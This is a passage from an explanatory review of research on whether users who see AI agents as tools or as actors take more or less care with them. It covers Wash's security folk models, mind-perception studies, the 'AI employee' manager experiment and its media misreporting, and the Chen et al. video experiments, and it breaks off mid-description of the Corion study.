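# How seeing AI as a tool or as an actor affects the care people take with it

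## What folk theories of AI are and why they might affect care

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions toward a goal, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who use agents have informal ideas, or folk theories, about what an agent is. On the tool view, an agent only does what its user sets it to do, while on the actor view, it chooses its own means or goals and acts on them. Either view could change how much care people take, but it isn't obvious whether they would take more or less. Few researchers have measured both people's views and their care in the same study.

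Suppose a bookkeeper is about to connect an agent to the folder where her firm keeps its receipts. She is using Claude Cowork, a product from the AI company Anthropic that can read and change files in the folders a user connects. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, she can describe the outcome she wants, step away and come back to finished work, such as an expense report made from a folder of receipts. First, she has to decide whether to connect one folder or several, and whether to have the agent pause for her approval before it acts, have an automated check screen its actions, or do without both.

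Suppose someone uses an AI agent to prepare a tax report from her receipts. If she thinks of the agent as a tool, she may copy the receipts into a separate folder and check the finished report line by line, because she considers herself solely responsible for what she submits. Or she may give it access to everything and leave it unattended, because she doesn't expect a tool to rearrange her files on its own. If she thinks of it as an actor, she may withhold the payroll records, as she would from a temp on the first day. Or she may give it all her records, as she would an experienced colleague, and expect it to answer for any mistakes.

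Anthropic's advice to users draws on the views of AI as a tool and as an actor. *Use Claude Cowork safely* holds users responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases and messages. It also recommends that they build trust gradually, "like you would with a new colleague".

### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people, usually non-specialists, use to understand and predict how a technology behaves. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, regardless of the expertise of the person giving it, so specialists can hold folk theories too. Lin sorts popular theories of language models, the text-generating systems on which current agents typically run, into two families. Deflationary theories dismiss the model as "just autocomplete", while anthropomorphic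 theories attribute human traits to it and treat it as a budding mind or agent. Lin argues that each family exaggerates a real feature of these systems and treats it as an explanation of the whole. The tool view and the actor view resemble these families but do not match them exactly, since someone can believe that an agent is only autocomplete and still expect it to do things nobody requested.

Mental models are closely related to folk theories, and some authors use the two terms interchangeably. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, describe mental models as internal simulations of the world that people use to predict what an AI system will do and to make decisions. The research methods differ, however. Researchers who elicit folk theories care more about what users believe than whether they are right, as *People Can Accurately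 Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) explains. Those who measure mental models generally use quantitative methods.

How careful people are with AI need not depend on how accurate their theory of it is. A user who imagines that an agent has moods may back up her files for that reason, and the backup works as well as one made for a better reason. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research in which inaccurate or incomplete mental models had opposite effects, leading some people to rely on a system too much and others to distrust it without cause.

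People with different backgrounds can also interpret the same AI behavior differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users with a computer-science background or long experience of language models read the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices read it as the system's own autonomous act and found it uncanny. These findings describe how users interpreted the nonsense and felt about it, but not which group checked the next answer more carefully.

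Much of the research on folk theories of algorithms concerns social media feeds, where a wrong theory does little harm. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) applies the idea to semi-autonomous cars, whose drivers must keep revising their theories as they meet unfamiliar situations and as software updates change how the car behaves. An agent with access to a work folder is more like the car than the feed, because a user with a wrong theory can lose files.

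### Hackers, viruses and home computers

The idea that folk theories determine which precautions people take comes from computer security. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, began by asking why home users remained vulnerable even though a large industry sold protection and gave advice. These users run their own computers without training, and attackers take over the machines and join them into networks, known as botnets, to attack others.

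Wash interviewed home users about the threats they believed they faced and identified eight folk models: four of viruses and other malicious software, and four of hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to run and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest of the advice. A person who skips a precaution may therefore be reasoning sensibly from a model of the threat in which that precaution has no purpose. Wash thought gaps in these models helped explain why botnets are so hard to eliminate. A hypothetical owner who thinks that a virus wrecks the computer it infects, for example, would have no reason to look for one that leaves the computer running and uses it to attack strangers.

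Interviews can bring out the reasons people give, but they cannot establish how common each model is or whether a person would have behaved differently with another one. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, later surveyed a large representative sample of internet users in the United States about their security beliefs and the protective steps they regularly took. Many respondents held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and they were the least likely to report taking precautions. So how strongly people hold a theory may matter as well as its content. A user with no settled idea of what an agent is could be less careful than one who firmly sees it as a tool or as an actor. However, the survey relied on what people said they did, and the causation could run the other way, with taking precautions strengthening people's beliefs.

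Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI chatbots in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They had 21 participants work through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw a diagram of where they thought their data went. The researchers found four mental models, which differed in the chatbot's role; in one, it represented its parent company. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT, which used another company's booking plugin, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted ChatGPT with the third-party plugin more and had fewer concerns about it. This finding links people's theories to their trust, but not to the precautions they take. Participants used made-up personal details and stopped before submitting the booking, so they had little of their own to protect.

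### Seeing a mind in a machine

The actor view credits an agent with something like a mind. Psychologists call the attribution of mental capacities to something mind perception, and they can measure how far people do it. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested whether people treat mind as a single quantity that things have more or less of. The study collected 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared the characters in 78 pairs, rating which one in each pair had more of a single mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain.

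Respondents' ratings of eighteen capacities fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. Agency covered the other seven (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. A character could score high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, respondents gave God a lot of agency but little experience.

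Respondents also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with perceived experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. The punishment result is more relevant to precautions. If people hold a thing responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, a user who sees agency in an AI system may feel less responsible herself. But these correlations cover thirteen characters, of which only Kismet was a machine, and respondents did not have work to entrust to it.

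Pauketat and colleagues cite later studies that found one dimension rather than two, and others that found three by splitting agency into cognitive and planning capacities. The two-part division is still the most useful for AI agents. Perceived agency is how capable people think a system is of planning, deciding and acting, and perceived experience is how capable they think it is of feeling and being conscious.

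People can also speak of a machine's aims without believing that it has any. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer. In principle the player could predict its moves from its physical state or its program, but with a good machine both methods are hopeless. It works better to assume that the computer has certain information and goals, and to work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He regarded it as a practical choice that doesn't require anyone to claim that the computer really has beliefs. People can also drop the stance at will, as when a player adopts it during the game and afterwards goes back to the program to improve the machine.

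Dennett also noted that predictions from a machine's design fail when the machine malfunctions, and predictions from its supposed goals fail when the design is poor. This suggests that users who see an agent as a tool, and so reason from its intended function, will not foresee a breakdown, while users who see it as an actor, and so reason from its presumed goals, will not foresee a stupid move.

So a user's choice of words is weak evidence of her theory of AI. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that we can think of a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might need a brain. The bookkeeper may say that the agent "wanted" to rename her files without believing that it has desires.

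### Autonomy and perceived agency

The agency people see in a system is different from its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Developers can set the level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a simple one that processes calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy. When the bookkeeper switches approvals off, she moves from something like an approver to something like an observer, though her idea of what the agent is may not change.

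Research on care has to separate the effect of an agent's actual autonomy from the effect of people's folk theories about it. People may take more precautions with a more autonomous agent because it poses a greater risk, regardless of their folk theories. A better test is to compare users who have different folk theories about the same agent.

Neither view fully fits current AI agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities, including autonomy, planning, decision-making and learning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Chai and Railton write that in today's AI agents, people mostly set the goals and the system works out the sub-goals and plans. The tool view is therefore roughly right about who sets the goals, and the actor view about who works out how to reach them. The bookkeeper, for example, chose the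 expense report but not every step the agent took to produce it.

### What counts as care

A precaution is a step that limits possible harm. For someone using an agent, precautions come in four kinds:

- Limiting access beforehand. Anthropic suggests a dedicated working folder, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, the college's advice on the same product, recommends connecting only the folders that a task needs.
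- Watching during the work. This includes action approval, a user's decision to let an agent carry out a particular operation it has asked to perform. It also includes looking out for odd behaviour, such as the agent opening files that the user never mentioned.
- Checking afterwards. The bookkeeper compares the totals in the report with the receipts.
- Keeping actions reversible. She makes a backup before she starts, and she does not leave the agent to send messages or make purchases on a schedule, because she could not easily undo them.

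Making a backup takes one decision, whereas watching an agent takes attention for as long as the task runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This fatigue could set in whatever the user believes about the agent. A folk theory might therefore affect how someone sets up a task but not how closely they watch it an hour later.

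### Four competing predictions

Seeing an AI agent as a tool could make users careful because it leaves them responsible for its output, including any errors. This effect should be clearest in how carefully they check the output before putting their names to it.

Seeing AI as a tool could also make users careless. A user who expects the AI to do nothing beyond her instructions has no reason to restrict its access or monitor it. Like the home users in Wash's study, she would skip precautions because her theory leaves out the risks they guard against.

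A user who sees an AI agent as an actor believes it could do something they do not want. This gives them a reason to limit what the agent can access, monitor it, and make sure they can undo what it does. It gives them less reason to proofread a finished report, unless they also doubt the agent's competence.

Yet users who hold the actor view may take less care because they see the AI as competent and answerable for its work. A person can hold either belief, about skill or about blame, without the other. Gray and colleagues found a link between agency and deserved punishment, which makes it plausible that users hold the belief about blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, likewise argues that users' explanations of a system shape whether they blame the system, its designers or themselves.

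More than one of these competing predictions can be true. Someone who sees AI as an actor might guard her folders more closely but read the results less closely, and a study that recorded only one of those habits would miss the other. The cases that follow test the four predictions. Most of the studies measured either what people think an agent is or what they do about it, so what each result shows depends on which of the two the study measured.

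## Managers who reviewed work by an "AI tool" or an "AI employee"

A randomized experiment on human resources (HR) and finance managers comes closest to testing these predictions. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked managers to find errors in documents described as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Managers in the same profession all got the same documents. Across the whole sample, the description did not significantly affect how well managers found the errors. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organizational charts, those told the work came from an AI employee did worse than those told it came from an AI tool.

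Wiles and colleagues directly measured one precaution, checking the work afterwards. They also measured whether managers asked someone else to check it, which is harder to classify as a precaution, and whom they held responsible. They did not measure the managers' folk theories of AI, such as whether they thought it chose its own means or goals. Managers who read about an "AI employee" may still have thought of it as ordinary software.

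### AI agents on the organizational chart

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, but later retreated from part of the plan after a backlash. Other firms have continued to treat AI as an employee. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that the company's AI system had a job description and performance targets and was "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

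Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent that an organization has given a standing role, for example with access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. The underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates. Their invented example is Heath Ledger, an accounts-payable agent with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts a short approval memo for each invoice and schedules routine invoices for payment. A human manager still has to sign off before any money leaves the firm, and the experiment imitates that sign-off.

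The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives recruited through a commercial network of experts. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, they were in the United States, Canada and the European Union. In the survey, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. These figures don't measure the share of firms that have adopted the practice, because they cover managers in two professions, several of whom may work at the same large firm. Among managers who reported agents on a chart, 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others.

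People can see an AI agent as a colleague without putting it on an organization chart. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose research institute employs Wiles's co-authors. In that survey, 76% of executives said they viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Firms that put agents on the chart still call AI a tool. Among managers who said their organization lists agents this way, 51% said it framed AI as a teammate and 76% said it framed AI as a tool, so many of them must hear both.

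### Three descriptions of the same drafts

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. The experiment ran from January 9 to 16, 2026, according to the study's entry in a public registry of trials, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The preliminary draft of March 13, 2026, dates the survey and the experiment to January 2025, but that must be a misprint, because Boston University's ethics board did not exempt the study from review until December 2025.

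Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible, highlighting and commenting on mistakes. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budget documents. The State of Brand, a trade blog, describes two of the planted errors. According to one budget document, a contract would reduce costs, but expenses went up in the attached spreadsheet. A job description for an entry-level post required more than ten years of experience.

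Before starting, each manager read one of three short introductions, which the researchers assigned at random. The finance versions went as follows:

- **AI tool.** The manager had used an AI tool to draft the budget documents, having recently started using it for this kind of work.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted the documents. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report, and it appeared on the department's organizational chart.
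- **Human employee.** Alex, "your employee", had drafted the documents. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the chart, and had come from a similar role at another company.

Both AI introductions explained that the system generated budget documents using natural language processing, so the managers who read about ALEX-3 knew it was software. But the introductions differ in more than the word "employee". In the AI tool version, the manager has produced the drafts herself with software that is new to her. In the AI employee version, somebody else assigned ALEX-3 to her team half a year ago. She might check its work less because it has a longer track record, whether or not she thinks of it as an employee. Any difference between the groups is therefore an effect of the whole description, and the word "employee" alone might have a smaller effect.

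Some managers also missed or forgot the description of who had drafted the work. Afterwards, 76% of the AI tool group and about 89% of the AI employee group correctly named the drafter. Including managers who never took in the description would make its effect look smaller than it was.

### Scoring the reviews

A manager could catch every error by flagging every line, so a count of errors caught would reward the wrong thing. Wiles and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that she flags. F1 is a kind of average of the two that stays low if either of them is low:

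F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors. Her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her F1 score is 0.50. If she flagged 100 passages instead and caught all 20 errors, her recall would rise to 1, but her precision would fall to 0.20 and her F1 score to 0.33.

In the AI tool group, average precision was 0.71 and average recall was 0.41. These managers' flags were mostly correct, but they missed more than half of the errors. One hundred of the 813 managers have no F1 score because they submitted no reviewed documents.

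After the review, the researchers asked managers whether they wanted someone else to check the documents too. Nearly everyone said yes when the request had no stakes (97% of the AI tool group), so this question was little help in identifying who felt a need for another review. The researchers then asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. With these stakes, 46% of the AI tool group asked for another review. Wiles and colleagues treat this version as their main measure of escalation, the passing of work to another reviewer.

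Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leaders and the AI system, with an option for anyone else. This measures perceived accountability, which is how much responsibility people assign to each party, regardless of who is actually answerable.

### What the managers did

The table gives the effect of reading about an AI employee instead of an AI tool, with the AI tool group's average in brackets. Escalation is in percentage points and accountability in points out of 100.

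| Outcome | All managers | Firms without AI agents on the chart | Firms with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Requests for extra review, with stakes | +3 (46%) | −3 (45%) | +22 (50%) |
| Accountability given to oneself | −2 (59) | +1 (62) | −9 (51) |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3 (14) | +2 (12) | +8 (19) |

None of the effects for all managers is significant at the 5% level. The closest is a 3-point rise in the accountability they assigned to the AI, which is significant at the 10% level. Based on these figures, a firm with no AI agents on its organization chart that starts calling its software an employee would see little change in how well its managers check the AI's work.

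At firms with AI agents on the org chart, the F1 score fell by 16% and requests for extra review rose by 44%, both relative to their starting levels. Recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30. In documents with 20 errors, that would mean catching six instead of seven or eight.

In the same subgroup, managers who read that Alex was a person scored 0.052 higher than those who read about an AI tool, and were 14 percentage points less likely to ask for extra review. So reviewing a subordinate's work doesn't by itself explain the drop with ALEX-3. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as something between a tool and a human subordinate, and give it less scrutiny than either.

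One would not expect this result from managers' accounts of their own habits. In the survey, 66% of managers at firms with AI agents on the org chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of managers at other firms.

### How far to trust the subgroup

All the evidence that the label matters comes from one subgroup, roughly a quarter of the sample. If the subgroup's share was the same in the experiment as in the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each description. The managers answered the question about charts a week before they read any description, so the label cannot have influenced who was in the subgroup.

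A subgroup result needs a direct test of whether the effect differs between the two kinds of firm. For the F1 score, the difference is 0.084 with a standard error of 0.039, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be large or almost zero. The evidence is stronger for escalation, where the difference is 25 points with a standard error of about 9. It is weaker for accountability, where the shift away from the manager and the shift toward the AI both differ between the two kinds of firm at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

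These tests are most convincing if the researchers chose the subgroup in advance, because anyone who splits a sample in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup with an apparent effect. The public part of Bedard's registry entry lists error detection, escalation, confidence, preferences about governance and attitudes to AI as outcomes. It names three characteristics that the researchers would balance across the groups (profession, how often managers review others' work, and how often they use AI), but it doesn't mention organizational charts. The full analysis plan is private. Heil (2026) discusses a later version of the paper in a blog post with the same title, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and notes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

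The researchers do have a reason for choosing it, a theory from organizational sociology that a category starts to shape behaviour once formal structures make the category seem legitimate. "AI employee" may sound like marketing to managers who have never seen an agent on an organizational chart, whereas those who have would take it as a description of how their firm works. This reason is plausible, but plausible reasons are easier to find once the results are known.

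To check whether the chart was a proxy for something else, Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis with daily AI use, employment in the technology industry and firm size in its place. None of these produced the same pattern. The charts are more common at large firms, but the AI employee label moved less than 1 point of accountability to the AI at firms with at least 1,000 employees, compared with 5.5 points at smaller firms. Firm size is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

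The result could have other explanations, such as seniority. Middle managers made up 43% of those who reported agents on the chart and 30% of the rest, and the researchers did not test whether this mattered. Their comparison with the human label is the same regression with a different reference group, so the key figures are identical and it does not confirm the result a second time.

Most importantly, the researchers randomized the label, but each firm had chosen whether to put agents on its org chart. The experiment can therefore show that the label affected managers at firms that had done so, but not that putting agents on the chart made those managers susceptible to it.

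The estimates have barely changed across the paper's revisions. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) covers the July 1 version, retitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and reports the same 16% drop in the same subgroup. Heil, writing in November about a version subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability", reports 17%, with the figures for escalation and accountability unchanged. These versions all analyze the same dataset, so a new sample of managers at firms with agents on their org charts would be a better test.

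### Trust or responsibility

If the subgroup result is real, managers might check an AI employee less because they think it is good at its job, or because they think they aren't responsible for its mistakes. These explanations match the two beliefs that could make people careless when they see AI as an actor.

The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that managers felt less responsible for an AI employee's work, rather than more confident in it. Those who read about an AI employee rated themselves no more confident about signing off on the documents than those who read about a tool, whether or not their firm had agents on its organisation chart. They also asked for more outside review, which would be odd if they thought the drafts were excellent. Wiles told Dunham that such managers are "kicking it down the road" because they have already decided that the work is not their job. She compared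 this to calling a spreadsheet Steve. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called it Steve, they might come to believe that the mistake was Steve's.

Another part of her explanation is that managers tend to assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. That is trust in the employer more than in the software, and the experiment didn't measure it.

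Managers who read about Alex, the human employee, gave their team 12 more points of accountability than those who read about the AI tool, presumably because Alex belonged to the team. Yet they checked the work no worse, so assigning responsibility to a subordinate doesn't by itself make a manager careless. A manager may check a human subordinate's work because she expects to explain its errors to him or to her own boss. With an AI employee, she may feel that errors are someone else's and feel no duty to supervise. The experiment can't settle this, because accountability and checking changed together and the researchers manipulated neither separately.

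### An employee that nobody can discipline

A firm can retrain, reassign or dismiss a human employee who makes mistakes, but doing the same to an AI system doesn't make the system answerable. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that arises when people assign responsibility to the AI but only humans and organizations can face the consequences.

In one interview, the researchers asked a manager whose fault it is when the AI makes a mistake. The manager said that no one would give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus, but that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports another interview, at an organization with an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people say that Kevin made a mistake and ask why Kevin did it.

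In the experiment, managers at firms with AI agents on the org chart gave themselves 51 of 100 points of accountability when they read about an AI tool and about 42 when they read about an AI employee. The AI's share rose from 19 to about 27, so they still held themselves more accountable than the AI. Managers at other firms gave themselves 62 points when they read about an AI tool. The managers were judging their own work, and outside observers may divide the blame differently.

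Wiles and colleagues connect the gap to a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. Real authority usually belongs to whoever has the information. A manager who signs off on ALEX-3's budget without reading it closely keeps her formal authority and has still approved any errors in it, but in practice the draft determined the outcome.

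The researchers recommend that firms name a human owner for every agent, set minimum standards for review and make sure extra reviews add to careful checking instead of replacing it. The experiment did not test any of these measures. Another version could tell some managers that they were personally responsible for ALEX-3's errors, to test whether naming an owner restores the lost care.

### Is asking for a second review careful?

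The rise in requests for extra review is the hardest result to interpret. Asking for a second reviewer is a precaution, since that person may catch what the first one missed, but it also moves the work, and perhaps the blame, to somebody else. Heil reports that the later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect and suggests that managers make the request because it leaves a record that they did not sign off alone.

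Under the experiment's rules, asking was worthwhile for managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors. The average manager had, so asking was often the right decision. Wiles and colleagues recorded whether each manager's choice fitted her performance, meaning that she asked after a poor review or declined after a good one. In the subgroup, labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make a fitting choice.

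They may not have known it, though. When the researchers compared the choices with how well the managers thought they had done, the label made no clear difference. The managers seem to have asked more often in general, which was usually correct because many of them had missed most of the errors.

The experiment did not include a second reviewer, so it can't show whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same share that managers in the subgroup caught with the tool label, and that managers who catch many errors ask for another review as often as those who catch few. With the tool label, managers catch 37% of the errors and half of them ask for another review. With the employee label, they catch 30% and 72% of them ask. In both cases, about 49% of the errors would be caught in total, so the firm would pay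 for more reviews under the employee label and get equally good documents. If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafter as an AI employee and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total would fall to 45%.

The stakes also differ in a real office. In the experiment, a manager lost three tickets for an unnecessary request, whereas at work most of the burden falls on the colleague who has to do the review. Kropp, who co-wrote the paper, told Rogelberg that shifting responsibility in this way creates "churn and excess overhead".

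### "18% fewer errors"

Most people who have heard of this experiment have probably heard a simpler version of the result. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, is a Harvard Business Review article by three of the paper's authors and another BCG researcher. BCG's summary of the article states that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only at firms with AI agents on their organization charts.

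The 18% figure is close to the subgroup's result if "errors identified" means recall, which fell by about 19% for that subgroup in the March draft. The 16% in the paper refers to the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. The claim is wrong for managers in general, because recall fell by about 1% across the full sample, which could easily be due to chance.

Much of the coverage then left out the subgroup. In *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (MIT Technology Review), O'Donnell (2026) told readers that treating an AI as a coworker would make them do a worse job if they were anything like the managers in the study. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) tied the 16% to firms with agents on the chart but presented the 44% rise in requests for review as if it applied to everyone. Rogelberg added that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their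 jobs and had less trust in how their firms would use AI. But in the March draft, the label had no effect on worries about job security. The draft reports greater worry and lower trust only as correlations in the earlier survey, among managers whose leaders already described AI as a teammate.

Krass and Dunham had described the results accurately. Krass reported that the differences among the three groups were generally too small to be significant, and Dunham wrote in the magazine Human Resources Director that for most managers the label "barely" changed anything. Four months later the same magazine published Smith (2026), *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, which gave the figures 18%, 44% and 9% without mentioning the subgroup. An HR director who relied on that article might forbid staff to name their software, even at a firm where the experiment gives little reason to think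 a name affects how carefully anyone checks the software's work.

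## Experiments that describe AI as a machine, a companion or an autonomous being

Wiles and colleagues measured how well managers checked an AI's work, but not what the managers thought the AI was. Other researchers have described AI to people in different ways and then asked them what they believe about it. These experiments show that a short description can lead people to see more of a mind in AI and to think it slightly more dangerous. There is much less evidence that such descriptions change how people use AI.

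### Three videos about language models

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. They ran the study in November 2024 and screened out anyone with a background in computer science or more than basic knowledge of AI.

Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator, similar openings and endings, and an explanation of how models learn from huge amounts of text. The rest of each video drew on one of Dennett's three approaches to a complex system, which focus on its physical workings, its intended function or its supposed goals.

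- **Machine.** The narrator explained that a language model produces text by predicting one word after another. Given the start of a sentence about a favorite summer activity, it assigns a probability to every word it knows and picks one of the likeliest, such as "beach".
- **Tool.** The narrator listed uses for language models, such as summarizing text and practising for interviews, and gave tips for getting better results, such as making requests specific.
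- **Companion.** The narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who cares about you, and called the models "social and intelligent beings". The model appeared on screen as a robot, whereas in the other two videos it was a box.

Participants then rated current language models on 40 capacities, such as remembering things, doing computations, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues used a statistical analysis of the answers to sort the capacities into three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The table compares people who watched the companion video with everyone else, including those who watched no video.

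| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

Every difference except the physiological one was statistically significant. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the narrator told them. However, the researchers had asked viewers to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from the video, so some may have been repeating its message without believing it.

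The companion video also left most viewers far from the actor view. The "emotional" group of capacities included intentions, free will and beliefs, the capacities that someone with the actor view would attribute to an agent. Even viewers of the companion video rated this group close to the bottom of the scale on average.

The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change how much people attributed mental capacities to language models. Ratings of emotional capacities were already too low to fall much, but ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen and did not. Both videos did raise people's confidence that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.39 after the tool video and 5.15 after the machine video, compared with 4.70 among people who watched no video.

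Viewers of the tool video also said they trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). This counts somewhat against the idea that people trust an AI more when they see a mind in it. It fits better with the prediction that the tool view makes people careless, because a user who feels in control may see less need to check the output. But the tool video included advice on getting useful results, which could have raised trust and confidence without changing what viewers thought a language model is.

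### Did the videos change how people used the answers?

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that watched nothing, and added a task. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response from a fictitious language model called Theta.

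Chen and colleagues had prepared Theta's responses in advance. Half were wrong and half contradicted themselves, with contradictions in some of the correct responses and some of the wrong ones. One contradictory response stated that diving at Port Royal is possible, then that the Jamaican government has banned it completely, and then that licensed companies offer dives there. They measured reliance by how often a participant's own answer matched Theta's.

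The companion video again led people to see more mental capacities in language models, but it did not significantly change how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% after no video.

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Across all participants, those who credited language models with more cognitive capacities also agreed with Theta more often. If crediting them with more capacities caused the greater agreement, the half-point rise in cognitive ratings from the companion video would increase agreement by only one or two percentage points, which is less than each group's margin of error of about five points.

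The machine video made viewers more likely to reject Theta's responses when it contradicted itself. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They agreed with the consistent responses about as often as everyone else (87% against 85%), so they did not distrust Theta in general.

This result comes closest of any in these experiments to showing that a description made people more careful, because people have to read a response to spot a contradiction in it. It also suggests that people can see AI as a tool in two ways. Learning that a model picks likely words one at a time gives people a reason to expect contradictions, but learning what the model is useful for does not, and the tool video had no such effect.

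But the extra care probably did not help anyone answer correctly. Half of the self-contradictory responses gave the right answer, so participants who rejected all of them would have been right as often as those who accepted all of them. They would have had to look up the answers to do better.

Some of the other measures come closer to showing whether people checked Theta's answers. When Theta contradicted itself, participants spent about 77 seconds on the question instead of 57, and they were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43% against 22%). But Chen and colleagues broke these figures down by type of response, not by video, so we can't tell from them whether any of the descriptions made people check more.

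Using Theta also changed what people believed about language models. Some participants rated the models before the task and others after it. The average cognitive rating was 5.8 before the task and 5.4 after it among those who had watched the companion video, and 5.3 before and 4.8 after among those who had watched the tool video. A few minutes with an unreliable model lowered the ratings by about as much as the companion video had raised them. If the same is true of agents, a description may matter most before users have much experience with an agent, which is also when they decide what the agent can access.

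### An assistant that acts by itself and an assistant that feels

The companion video combined the ideas that a language model has its own preferences and that it cares about the user. Pauketat and colleagues separated similar ideas by describing an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

Three pilot studies with 374 people first examined what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to non-specialists. Participants associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control. They associated sentience mainly with feelings and awareness, but also with free will, so the two ideas overlap in ordinary use.

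The four main experiments had 2,702 American participants. All of them read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and finds and summarizes information. The descriptions varied as follows:

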